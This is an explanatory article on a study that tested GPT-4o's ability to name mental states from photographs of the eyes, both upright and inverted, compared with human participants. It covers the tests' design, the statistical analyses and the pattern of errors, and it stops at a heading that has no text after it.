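# "GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes": the study by Strachan, Becchio and colleagues

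## What did the study test, and how?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, feel, want or believe. People rely on it all day, mostly without noticing. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a friend near a closed window who remarks that it is a bit hot, which the listener understands as a polite request to open the window. Psychologists have devised dozens of tests of this ability since the term appeared in 1978, and some psychologists now give the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

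The 2024 study gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 five tests based only on short texts, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, social blunders and stories about deception or persuasion. The human comparisons and follow-up experiments involved 1,907 people in total. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection but scored below them on social blunders, mainly because its replies did not give a definite answer.

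People also learn a great deal about each other from faces. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, tested whether the skill that language models show with written stories extends to pictures. Their paper, *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, studied GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in May 2024. A multimodal model is a language model that takes in images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. The researchers gave GPT-4o two versions of a test in which people name a mental state from a photograph of the eyes. It scored higher than people when the faces were upright and lower when they were upside down.

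### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The older of the two tests is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or RMET. It consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region, cropped from magazine pictures, each with four words to choose from. One item shows a man's eyes with the words "serious", "ashamed", "alarmed" and "bewildered", and the correct answer is "serious". Someone who guesses on every item will get about nine right.

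The first version of the test, from 1997, had 25 photographs and only two words to choose from for each, usually opposites such as "sympathetic" and "unsympathetic", which made it too easy. In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version* (2001), Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues added photographs, doubled the number of words and tried to choose wrong answers with the same emotional tone as the right one. They also dropped basic emotions such as happiness and fear, which even young children recognise. The revised test covers only a small part of theory of mind. Baron-Cohen and colleagues point out that it tests recognition of the kind of mental state a person is in (compassion, say) but not its content (compassion for her mother's loss).

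Baron-Cohen and colleagues designed the RMET for a clinical purpose, to detect mild social difficulties in adults of normal intelligence who can pass the theory-of-mind tests written for children. In their study, 15 men with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism averaged 21.9 out of 36, against 26.2 for 122 adults from the general population. All 15 scored at least 33 when they judged only whether the eyes belonged to a man or a woman, so poor eyesight or inattention does not explain the gap. Researchers have since used the RMET far beyond autism. *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues, 2024) lists studies of schizophrenia, depression, borderline personality disorder and Alzheimer's disease, and notes that the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended the test. *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust* (Young,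 2025) reports a tally of more than 1,500 studies and at least 39 languages, as well as recent doubts about the test's validity.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues based the answer key on agreement between people, because nobody knows what the people in the magazine photographs were thinking. They tested this agreement in two rounds. First, two of the researchers wrote a target word and three wrong words for each of 40 photographs and showed these to groups of eight judges. If fewer than five judges picked the target, or more than two picked the same wrong word, the researchers rewrote the item and tried it on new judges. They then gave the 40 items to 225 Cambridge students, library users and adults in evening classes. They kept an item if at least half of these people chose the target and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. Four items failed, including one on which 40 percent chose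 the same wrong word and 32 percent chose the target.

The researchers acknowledged that the thresholds were arbitrary, and on one item they kept, only 52 percent chose the target answer. They relied on consensus because, they said, nobody has an objective way to tell from a face which mental state lies behind it. An RMET score, whether a human's or a machine's, therefore measures agreement with the majority view of a few hundred adults in England around the year 2000, not whether the respondent was right about the person in the picture.

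### The multiracial version

Kim and colleagues designed the second test, the Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET), to address several weaknesses of the first. Every face in the RMET is White, and some of its vocabulary is hard. Its correct answers for women include "flirtatious" and "fantasizing", while those for men include "insisting" and "defiant". The MRMET uses 37 colour photographs of White and non-White faces. Its designers kept the words to a fifth-grade reading level and avoided target words they considered gendered.

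The researchers also changed how the correct answers were determined. Professional actors from Boston theatres each received a word on a sheet of paper and portrayed it on camera. The researchers then cropped the frame where the expression peaked to show only the eyes and eyebrows. The word on the paper became the correct answer, which gives the MRMET a kind of ground truth that the RMET lacks.

The answer key is a qualified ground truth because it records what an actor meant to convey, which need not be what the actor felt. A trained performer's idea of "nervous" may be clearer or more conventional than the look of someone who is actually nervous. Agreement among viewers also influenced which items were selected. Kim and colleagues started with 109 candidates, favoured those that correlated well with a short form of the RMET, and checked that the actor's word matched the word most people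 chose. An expression that most people read differently from how the actor intended it was therefore unlikely to be included. For one of the 37 items, they later changed the correct answer to bring it into line with the rest of the test.

This selection produced two tests that behave almost identically. Scores on half of one test correlated with scores on half of the other (0.39 and 0.41) nearly as strongly as with scores on the remaining half of the same test (0.43 and 0.45). The MRMET is somewhat harder, as volunteers on a public testing website averaged 63.4 percent on it and 70.5 percent on the RMET. Similar results on both tests therefore suggest that the outcome doesn't depend on the particular photographs used, but they are not evidence from two independent measures of theory of mind.

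Another reason to want a newer test was that the RMET may well have been in GPT-4o's training data, since it has been freely available, answers included, for over two decades. The journal article on the MRMET came out in April 2024, after the October 2023 training cutoff that OpenAI gives, but that date alone cannot rule out that the MRMET was in the training data too. Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2022) had already described the test in a preprint, *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, and thousands of volunteers had taken it online in 2020 and 2021. This does not prove that the photographs and answers were in the training data.

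### Why turn the faces upside down?

People are markedly worse at recognising faces and reading expressions when the picture is upside down. Psychologists call this drop the inversion effect and have studied it since the late 1960s. It is a useful test because rotating a picture preserves every line, shadow and patch of contrast and changes only the familiar arrangement. A respondent who matched isolated details, regardless of how they sit in the face, should lose little accuracy when the photograph is turned upside down. A large drop suggests that performance depends on the face being upright, whether because the viewer takes in the arrangement of the parts as a whole or because long experience has tuned the viewer to upright faces.

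Researchers have long disagreed about which of these explanations is correct for people, and about whether inversion changes how people process a face or only makes the same process less efficient. Testing GPT-4o on inverted images showed whether it had the same weakness as people, and gave the study a second set of wrong answers to compare with the first.

### How people and GPT-4o took the tests

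The team recruited human participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. The team didn't allow phones or tablets because participants could turn them round, and two of the 53 people recruited for the RMET were excluded under this rule.

The researchers queried the gpt-4o-2024-08-06 version of the model between 22 August and 21 September 2024. They treated each run, meaning one complete pass of GPT-4o through a test, as the equivalent of one human participant. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to 0.8 so that runs could differ. They kept the chat history within a run and cleared it between runs.

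| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RMET | 51 participants | 25 upright runs, 25 inverted runs |
| MRMET | 400 participants | 200 upright runs, 200 inverted runs |
| Orientation | Upright and inverted faces mixed | One orientation per run |
| Form of answer | One of four buttons | Free text, which the researchers coded |
| Help with word meanings | Pop-up glossary on the RMET | None |

Each person saw each photograph only one way up, so 400 people gave 200 answers per photograph in each orientation, the same number as GPT-4o. The MRMET samples are much larger than the RMET ones because the team also planned to measure how much information the wrong answers carry, which is hard to estimate well from small samples. The researchers drew smaller and smaller groups from the open data of Kim and colleagues and found that 200 respondents were enough.

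People and GPT-4o saw the photographs in the same fixed order and answered the same question, "What emotion do the eyes in the image show?" This is a little narrower than the RMET's usual instruction, which asks what the person is thinking as well as feeling, and some answer options, such as "insisting", are hardly emotions. Because the wording was the same for both, it should not bias the comparison much.

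Part of any difference in how badly inversion hurts people and GPT-4o may come from how the test was arranged. People saw upright and inverted faces mixed together in one sitting, so the upright ones could remind them what eyes normally look like. Each GPT-4o run contained only one kind. Because the chat history stayed in place, an inverted run filled up with upside-down eyes and the model's replies to them, and an odd early answer could influence later ones.

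GPT-4o's refusals are a smaller concern. Human participants had to click one of the four words, but GPT-4o sometimes replied that it could not tell the emotion from the eyes alone. The researchers recorded these replies as missing, and they discarded and repeated the few runs that contained nothing else. The scores therefore describe GPT-4o's performance when it gives an answer, not how readily it gives one.

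The two hundred runs are repeated draws from a single model, given the same pictures in the same order, so one would expect their answers to vary less than those of two hundred people with different histories.

To compare accuracy the team used a logistic mixed-effects model, a form of regression suited to answers that are either right or wrong. If p is the probability that a given answer is correct, the model can be written as

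log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · GPT-4o + b₂ · inverted + b₃ · (GPT-4o × inverted) + u

Here "GPT-4o" is 1 for GPT-4o's answers and 0 for a person's, and "inverted" is 1 for upside-down faces and 0 for upright ones. The term u allows for some people, or some runs, doing better than others overall. The coefficient b₁ gives GPT-4o's advantage on upright faces, and b₃ measures whether inversion harms GPT-4o's performance more than people's. The statistical model has no matching term for the photographs, although some are far harder than others, so its results apply to these particular pictures. A firm claim about eyes in general would require an analysis that also accounts for variation between photographs.

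### From preprint to journal

The team posted the study as a preprint in October 2024. The peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in August 2026, as article 108992 in volume 181 of *Computers in Human Behavior*. Both abstracts give the same central findings. GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces and worse on inverted ones. Its errors were highly consistent, and their pattern differed from that of human errors only for inverted faces.

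Strachan and colleagues left two statements from the preprint's abstract out of the journal abstract. One was that GPT-4o read White faces more accurately than non-White faces, while the human sample showed no such difference. The other described inversion effects as a "human-like" signature of face processing in GPT-4o. That label fit poorly with the finding that inversion changed the pattern of GPT-4o's mistakes but left the human pattern largely as it was. These omissions don't mean the results were withdrawn, and "inversion effect" is still one of the article's keywords.

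## How well did GPT-4o read upright and inverted faces?

In both tests, GPT-4o scored higher than people on upright faces and lower than people on inverted ones. On the RMET, turning the photographs upside down lowered human accuracy by about 15 percent and GPT-4o's by more than 50 percent. The corresponding odds ratios were 1.99 for people and 11.67 for GPT-4o.

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The odds ratio here is the odds for upright faces divided by the odds for inverted ones. Suppose a person gets 70 percent of upright faces right, which is close to the usual human average on the RMET. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing by the human odds ratio of 1.99 gives odds of 1.17 for inverted faces, or a score of 54 percent (1.17 divided by 2.17). If GPT-4o gets 85 percent of upright faces right, its odds are 5.67.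 Dividing by its odds ratio of 11.67 gives odds of 0.49 for inverted faces, or a score of 33 percent.

The 70 and 85 percent figures are illustrations, because the preprint shows average scores only as points on a chart. If the published drop of more than 50 percent is in percentage points, as the human figures suggest, GPT-4o scored at most about 87 percent on upright faces and 37 percent on inverted ones. Inversion also cut GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer nearly six times as much as it cut people's (11.67 divided by 1.99).

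The MRMET showed the same pattern with far more data. On inverted faces, people still scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but GPT-4o scored below it. So something about the inverted pictures or the answer choices must have drawn GPT-4o towards wrong answers.

Refusals did not count as wrong answers, so they do not explain this result. They could still affect the comparison if GPT-4o refused more often on inverted faces, because its score there would then cover a more selective set of answers. The preprint's main text does not give the number of refusals in each orientation.

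### A second study of upright faces

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave GPT-4o both tests again in February 2025, using upright faces only. They took the human scores from Kim and colleagues' public data, which covers 17,680 people on the RMET and 9,295 on the MRMET. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| | People | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, ten examples | GPT-4o, all runs |
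|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMET | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MRMET | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In half of the 100 runs on each test, GPT-4o first received ten photographs from the dataset with their correct answers. If those photographs also counted towards the score, GPT-4o had some of the answers in advance. In the runs without examples, which are the fairer comparison, it scored 18 points higher than people on the RMET and 19 points higher on the MRMET. The result for upright faces therefore holds with different wording, different settings and a much larger human sample. Akben and colleagues did not test inverted faces, the other half of the original finding.

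They also examined whether GPT-4o could match the best human scorers. They ranked people and GPT-4o's runs separately from worst to best and compared scores at the same percentile. On the MRMET, GPT-4o led by 38 percentage points at the 3rd percentile, 17 at the median and 5 at the 97th, where it scored 0.90 and people 0.85. The RMET leads were similar, at 40, 17 and 4 points, but those figures are less reliable because two of the paper's tables conflict. One gives GPT-4o's lowest RMET score as 0.84, while the other gives a lower score, 0.77, at its 3rd percentile.

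Ranking the runs this way makes GPT-4o look slightly better than it is. The top-ranked people scored well partly because they are good at the test, whereas GPT-4o's runs all come from one model and differ mainly by chance and by whether they included examples. GPT-4o's average MRMET score of 0.83 falls between the 90th percentile of people (0.80) and the 95th (0.84), so a typical run beat about nine people in ten. People also got the highest individual scores on both tests, with 1.00 on the RMET and 0.97 on the MRMET, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 for GPT-4o's best runs.

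This lead over the average person was new. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues gave the RMET to ChatGPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard, soon after ChatGPT became able to process images in September 2023. ChatGPT-4 scored 26 and 27 out of 36 in two attempts, close to the human norm of 26.2. Bard scored 10 and 12, not reliably better than the 9 expected from guessing. GPT-4o's average in the 2025 study corresponds to about 32.

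### Had GPT-4o seen the answers before?

Some of the improvement could come from memory. Strachan and colleagues raise this concern about the RMET, which researchers have cited more than 8,000 times. They argue that the MRMET's publication date rules out memorization of that test, but the 2022 preprint and earlier online testing leave it possible.

The inverted runs are better evidence than the dates about whether GPT-4o had memorised the answers. The researchers kept the published order of the photographs and of the four options in every run, so a memorised answer key would have worked equally well on upright and inverted faces. GPT-4o's scores fell sharply on inverted faces, so it can hardly have been reproducing a key or choosing the most plausible word without using the picture.

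GPT-4o may have learned to associate particular photographs with particular answers. Turning a photograph upside down could also break such an association, so the drop in performance is not evidence against this kind of memorisation.

In Akben and colleagues' regressions, GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer were about 3.6 times the human odds on the RMET and 3.0 times on the MRMET, a difference that could be due to chance. If memorisation explained most of GPT-4o's success, its lead would probably be clearly larger on the RMET, which has been online for much longer. Memorisation may have added a few points on either test, but it is unlikely to account for the whole lead.

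### Why did inversion hurt GPT-4o so much?

Strachan and colleagues think GPT-4o probably showed an inversion effect because it saw far more upright than inverted faces in training. They cite a 2023 study by Dobs and colleagues, in which neural networks trained on photographs of upright faces did worse on inverted ones, and networks trained on inverted faces showed the reverse. Uneven training can therefore be enough to produce an inversion effect. It is harder to establish whether it produced GPT-4o's, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

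The drop may have little to do with faces in particular, since photographs of almost everything are mostly upright. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation at the time that its models had trouble with rotated images. If that weakness is general, GPT-4o might have as much difficulty with other upside-down objects as with upside-down eyes.

GPT-4o can usually tell that a picture is upside down. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed it 300 photographs in four orientations and asked how far each had been turned. It was right for 99 percent of the upright pictures, 93 percent of the upside-down ones, 69 percent of those turned a quarter turn anticlockwise and only 19 percent of those turned a quarter turn clockwise. Most of these photographs offer more clues to orientation than a narrow strip showing only eyes and eyebrows, so GPT-4o may judge the orientation of the test items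 less accurately. Still, a failure to notice the inversion is not the most likely explanation.

Correcting for the inversion is a different skill, and research from 2026 suggests that vision-language models (models that take in both pictures and text) are poor at it:

- *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that the strongest of twelve models were almost always right about whether an object had rotated between two views, but close to chance on how far.
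- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, asked 24 models to work out how a short string of letters or digits would look after a half turn. With four options to choose from, they averaged 26.1 percent.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, set nine models a similar task without answer options. The best got 6 percent right, although most of the nine could read the original string, and the string it turns into, almost perfectly when shown them.

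None of these experiments used upside-down faces, and the two by Wang's groups did not include GPT-4o, but they suggest how a general weakness could affect face reading. A person can try to picture the eyes the right way up before choosing a word, but a model that cannot do this has to interpret them as they appear, with the eyebrows underneath.

Human performance on objects fits this account. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on computer-generated objects, some upright and some rotated, with two names to choose from for each. People with unlimited time correctly identified 98.9 percent of the rotated objects. When they saw the picture for only a fraction of a second, their accuracy fell towards that of the image-recognition networks in the study, which suggests that people need extra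 processing time to recognize objects in unusual poses.

The same experiment comes closest to testing GPT-4o on inverted objects. GPT-4o named every upright object correctly and 84.8 percent of the rotated ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so it kept roughly 70 percent of its advantage over guessing when objects were rotated, but none when MRMET faces were inverted. Not all such models have this weakness, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7 percent of the rotated objects right.

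Rotation also reduces accuracy less for printed text than it did for faces. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract information from scanned receipts. It got 36.1 percent of the fields right when all the receipts were upright and 29.1 percent when they were spread evenly over four orientations. A quarter of the mixed set was still upright, so accuracy on the turned receipts was probably about 27 percent. The loss is modest, but GPT-4o did so poorly on upright receipts that the comparison is not very informative. *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025) describes earlier work in which multimodal models became less accurate once a document had turned by some tens of degrees, then recovered near 180 degrees. If GPT-4o behaves the same way, a half turn should be one of the easier rotations for it.

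These results make a general weakness with rotation a plausible part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. The main reason to think it could be the whole explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-4o could misread many details and still tell a teapot from a vacuum cleaner, but telling "threatening" from "scared" depends on small details around the eyes. Rotation could therefore barely affect the first judgement and ruin the second, even if GPT-4o treats faces like any other object.

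The control experiment would give the same version of GPT-4o inverted objects and inverted text in the same four-option format, with items chosen so that its upright scores match its scores on upright faces. A much larger drop for faces would suggest that the effect is specific to them, while equal drops would suggest a general difficulty with rotated images. Psychologists made this comparison in people decades ago, and the inversion effect became famous because it was larger for faces than for other objects such as houses. Without that comparison, GPT-4o's drop shows only that its success depended on the pictures being upright.

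A lack of inverted images in the training data could explain either outcome. A model trained on few upside-down images should struggle with inverted pictures of all kinds, and one trained on especially many upright faces might struggle most with inverted faces. The control would show how far the problem extends, but finding its cause would require experiments that vary the training, like those of Dobs and colleagues.

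### Did the race and sex of the face matter?

The preprint reports that GPT-4o did better with White faces than with non-White ones on the MRMET, but the human sample as a whole did not. The participants' own race mattered only for inverted faces, where White participants did better with White faces than with non-White ones. Strachan and colleagues connect GPT-4o's result with a 2024 study by Chhua and colleagues, which found that the accuracy of GPT-4o and other multimodal models in classifying facial expressions differed between racial groups.

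Both people and GPT-4o did better with women's faces than with men's. Inversion lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more on men's faces, and its accuracy fell below chance only on those. The male photographs may therefore account for much of the below-chance result on the whole test. Elyoseph and colleagues had found no such gap in ChatGPT-4, which made nine mistakes on men's faces and ten on women's over two attempts at the upright RMET, but only a large difference would show up in two attempts.

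The race and sex comparisons are less secure than the main result. The upright and inverted conditions used the same photographs, so each picture served as its own control. The White and non-White faces, however, are different photographs, with different expressions and answer choices, and the MRMET has only 37 photographs in total. A few unusually hard pictures in one group could produce a gap unrelated to race.

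The photographs on this test vary widely in difficulty. In Akben and colleagues' regression on their MRMET data, variation between items was more than twice as large as variation between respondents (0.88 against 0.34). The preprint's regression does not account for this variation, and running GPT-4o 200 times does not help, because every run uses the same 37 pictures. People found the White and non-White faces about equally hard, which is some reassurance, but a photograph that is easy for people can still be hard for GPT-4o. A stronger test would use many more faces and have White and non-White actors portray the same mental states, with the same four words for each.

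## What do GPT-4o's mistakes reveal?

Strachan and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers, to see whether GPT-4o and people misread faces in the same way. Scores alone don't show this, because two people can both score 70 percent on a test but make different kinds of mistakes. One might guess whenever the answer isn't obvious, so her mistakes follow no pattern, while the other regularly reads worry as anger. The analysis covered only the MRMET, for which they had collected much more data.

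### The confusion matrix

The analysis starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often respondents chose each answer for each mental state shown. The table has 17 rows, one for each state shown in the 37 photographs, some of which share a correct answer. It has 40 columns, one for each word used in the test. The row for "threatening" gives the share of respondents who correctly answered "threatening" and the shares who chose the three wrong options, "enraged", "angry" and "scared". The rest of the row is empty because the other words were not options for that state.

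Each mental state comes with the same three wrong options, so a table has 17 numbers for correct answers and 51 for mistakes. Some numbers combine answers to as many as five photographs, but eight of the 17 states appear in only one photograph. The researchers made four tables, one for people and one for GPT-4o in each orientation.

### How concentrated were the errors?

The first measure, the concentration index, shows how far the errors fall on a single wrong option. For each state the researchers ranked the three wrong options from most to least popular. They then averaged the results across states and fitted a curve:

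P(x) = exp(−λx) / [exp(−λ) + exp(−2λ) + exp(−3λ)], for x = 1, 2, 3

Here P(x) is the share of errors that fall on the option ranked x, and λ is the concentration index. If λ is 0, each wrong option gets a third of the errors, as expected from someone who picks wrong answers at random. If λ is ln 4, or about 1.39, each option gets a quarter as many errors as the one ranked above it, which gives shares of about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

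GPT-4o's errors were more concentrated than people's in both orientations. Inversion made GPT-4o's errors somewhat less concentrated and did not significantly change people's.

The method may exaggerate GPT-4o's lead on upright faces. If GPT-4o makes only one mistake on a mental state in 200 runs, all its errors on that state fall on one option, which looks like perfect concentration. The average leaves out states with no errors but seems to weight all the others equally, however few errors they have. This matters much less for inverted faces, where GPT-4o made many mistakes.

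### Did GPT-4o and people make the same mistakes?

Two respondents can have equally concentrated errors and still favour different wrong words. The researchers therefore calculated the rank correlation between the 51 error rates in one table and the 51 in another. A rank correlation is close to 1 if the errors have nearly the same order of frequency in both tables, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. They did the same for the 17 rates of correct answers.

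The correct answers were moderately similar in every comparison. Mental states that people found easy to identify tended to be easy for GPT-4o too, and those that were easy when the images were upright tended to be easy when the images were upside down.

People made much the same errors whether the faces were upright or inverted, but GPT-4o's errors on upright faces were not much like its errors on inverted ones. GPT-4o's errors were also more like people's when the faces were upright.

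The researchers give the example of a face whose correct answer is "threatening". People who got it wrong tended to answer "angry", whether the face was upright or inverted. GPT-4o made the same mistake on the upright face, but on the inverted face it systematically answered "scared", the error people made least often. The eyebrows might explain this. A threatening look usually pulls their inner ends down, and in an upside-down picture those ends point up, as they do in a frightened face. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the example comes from one photograph of a 22-year-old man. No other item in the test offers "angry" or "scared" as an answer.

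### How much information did the errors carry?

The third measure is based on mutual information, which shows how much an answer reveals about the state in the picture. The formula is

I = Σ P(s) · P(s′|s) · log₂ [P(s′|s) / P(s′)]

where s is the state shown, s′ is the answer given, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. The result is in bits. Answers unrelated to the pictures carry 0 bits, and perfect answers to four equally likely states carry 2.

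Correct answers contribute to this total, so the researchers had to separate out the part that comes from errors. They compared the real table with two altered versions that had the same correct answers. One version spread each state's errors evenly over the three wrong options, and its information is I_flat. The other put all of a state's errors on one option, chosen so that the answers distinguished the states as well as possible. Its information is I_conc, which the researchers estimated by trying a million random arrangements. The final index is

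information in errors = (I − I_flat) / (I_conc − I_flat)

It is 0 when the errors add nothing and 1 when they are as informative as they could be.

Suppose a test has four equally likely states and offers the same four words every time. A respondent is right 70 percent of the time, and the errors on each state split into 20, 5 and 5 percent of answers. Each state's most common error is a different word. The respondent uses all four words equally often, so the information is 2 bits minus the uncertainty that remains in each row of the table:

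I = 2 + 0.70 log₂ 0.70 + 0.20 log₂ 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.74

| | Correct | Three wrong options | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers (I) | 70% | 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.74 bits |
| Errors spread evenly (I_flat) | 70% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 bits |
| Errors all on one option (I_conc) | 70% | 30%, 0%, 0% | 1.12 bits |

The index is (0.74 − 0.64) / (1.12 − 0.64), or about 0.21.

Even perfectly concentrated errors are not always the most informative. If all the errors on the first three states went to the word for the fourth, and all the errors on the fourth went to the word for the first, the index would be only about 0.81, because the word for the fourth state could be a wrong answer to any of the other three.

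GPT-4o's errors carried more information than people's, whether the images were upright or inverted. Inverting the images reduced the information in GPT-4o's errors but made no significant difference to people's. Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently picks up information about mental states even when its answer is wrong, whereas people make mistakes more or less at random.

The index alone does not support the conclusion about GPT-4o, because the words on offer also help to identify the state. A respondent who could not see the photographs and always picked the same wrong word from each set of four would make perfectly concentrated errors. On average, these errors would also score above 0 for information, because the chosen word would help to identify the set and therefore the state.

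GPT-4o may have done something similar with inverted faces, choosing a preferred word when it could tell little from the picture. A tendency to pick the option in a certain position, such as the first, could also produce consistent errors, since each photograph's options came in the same order in every run. GPT-4o must have used the pictures to do so well on upright faces, but its consistent errors on inverted faces don't show that it used those pictures too.

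### Did GPT-4o's higher accuracy explain the difference?

GPT-4o's scores were similar from run to run, while people's scores varied widely. Mixing strong and weak test-takers might make human errors look more scattered than they would among people who did equally well, so the researchers looked for groups of people whose scores resembled GPT-4o's.

The researchers drew these groups from the open MRMET data of Kim and colleagues. A program picked 200 people at random, then swapped them for others one at a time, keeping the swaps that brought the group's average and spread of scores closer to GPT-4o's. Each run took 10,000 steps, and the researchers ran it 500 times to get 500 groups.

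The errors of these matched groups were about as scattered and uninformative as those of the original human sample. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's consistency on upright faces doesn't come from its high accuracy or narrow range of scores, since equally accurate people still chose different wrong answers. The control doesn't cover inverted faces because the public data contains none. Each matched group still contained 200 different people, while the GPT-4o sample was one model answering 200 times.

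### One model is not 200 people

A group's errors can look random even if no individual answers at random. Suppose a third of the people who misread a face would always answer "angry", a third "scared" and a third "enraged". Each person is consistent, but their pooled errors for that face are spread evenly, as random guesses would be.

The study cannot distinguish this from real guessing, because each person saw each photograph only once. It measured how consistently GPT-4o repeated its own answers, but how much different people agreed with each other. A closer human comparison would have the same people take the test repeatedly, with gaps long enough for them to forget their earlier answers.

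Akben and colleagues collected scores from 50 MRMET runs without examples, and GPT-4o got between 28 and 31 of the 37 photographs right in every one. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, was less than one photograph. It would have been about 2.4 photographs if GPT-4o had had the same 81 percent chance of being right on every photograph in every run. The much smaller actual figure suggests that it got nearly the same photographs right and wrong each time.

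### What happens when people and GPT-4o vote?

Akben and colleagues also tested whether pooling answers improves accuracy. They drew groups of 5 to 90 people from the public data and groups of the same sizes from GPT-4o's runs, using only answers for upright faces. The group's answer for each photograph was the word with the most votes. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Votes pooled | People, RMET | GPT-4o, RMET | People, MRMET | GPT-4o, MRMET |
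|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

When people's answers were put to a vote, groups of five roughly matched GPT-4o on either test, and larger groups did better. A vote gives the right answer whenever the correct word is the most popular, even if fewer than half the voters choose it. People's mistakes are spread over several words, so the correct one usually wins. GPT-4o tends to repeat the same wrong word, so taking more answers from it does little to correct its mistakes. Akben and colleagues compare repeated sampling of GPT-4o to asking one person the same question many times.

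Someone who doubts GPT-4o's reading of a face gains little by asking it again, because it will probably repeat any mistake. Strachan and colleagues warn that such errors don't cancel out, and that a system that regularly mistakes a threat for fear could mislead the people who rely on it.

Adding a few GPT-4o votes to a human group improved its score on the MRMET. Groups of 90 in which about a tenth of the votes came from GPT-4o scored 0.95, compared with 0.92 for people alone, or about one more photograph correct. So although GPT-4o's errors on upright faces resemble people's, they are not identical, and its votes can correct a group's answer when the human vote is close.

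### Does the answer key favour human groups?

The RMET almost guarantees that a large human group will do well, because its answer key was decided by a human vote. Even on the weakest item that Baron-Cohen and colleagues kept, 52 percent of people chose the target and only 20 percent chose the most popular wrong word. If 90 new people each chose with those same probabilities, the target would be the most common answer more than 99.9 percent of the time.

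The perfect human score therefore shows mainly that the online volunteers agreed with the English adults who set the key. GPT-4o's 0.93 means its usual answer differed from the human majority's on two or three of the RMET's 36 photographs. These differences are not necessarily misreadings, although Akben and colleagues infer from such results that GPT-4o would misread about 7 percent of emotional expressions, and that human groups should make decisions where accuracy is vital.

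The MRMET is a somewhat fairer test of group judgement because its key comes mainly from the words the actors portrayed. Human groups can be wrong by this standard. Groups of 90 missed about three photographs, while GPT-4o groups missed six or seven. The human lead was 10 percentage points, compared with 7 on the RMET, so an answer key based on agreement probably doesn't fully explain it. Some bias remains, because Kim and colleagues also considered the most popular answers when they chose the photographs.

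The finding that GPT-4o gains little from voting depends less on the answer key. Changing the key could raise or lower GPT-4o's scores, but pooling its answers cannot help much when nearly all of them are the same.

### A difference in degree or in kind?

Inversion makes people less accurate but leaves the pattern of their mistakes largely intact, which suggests that they process inverted faces in the same way as upright ones, only less efficiently. In GPT-4o the pattern changes, so Strachan and colleagues describe the effect as a difference in kind.

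The part of this argument about GPT-4o doesn't depend on treating runs as people, because it compares one model with itself. GPT-4o's score on inverted faces also supports this part, because it was below the chance level of 25 percent, and the model should not score below chance just because its usual way of reading faces works less well. Its answers to inverted faces are therefore more than a noisier version of its answers to upright ones. But the change could come from a preference for certain words when the picture is hard to interpret, in which case it would reveal little about how GPT-4o processes faces.

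The claim about humans is less certain. Individual people's errors could have changed while the average stayed stable, because changes in different directions can cancel out. No participant saw the same photograph in both orientations, so the study cannot show whether someone who misread an upright face would have misread the inverted one in the same way.

The comparison is also uneven because inversion reduced GPT-4o's accuracy much more than people's. People might also make different mistakes if a picture were hard enough to interpret. Researchers could check this by blurring upright photographs, or showing them very briefly, until human accuracy fell close to chance. If people then stopped making their usual errors too, the contrast between people and GPT-4o might reflect how hard the pictures were for each.

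## Does a high score mean that GPT-4o reads minds?

Strachan and colleagues conclude from the scores that GPT-4o can extract information about mental states from the small features around the eyes, although it processes that information differently from people. They suggest that such systems could become prominent in mental health assessment and social robotics, and that assistants with these skills could give people more empathetic support. They also urge caution because GPT-4o's consistent errors could bias how it reads people.

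These conclusions follow from the scores only if the test measures theory of mind in people and the same thing in a language model, and if the skill carries over from cropped photographs to ordinary social life.

### Does the RMET measure theory of mind in people?

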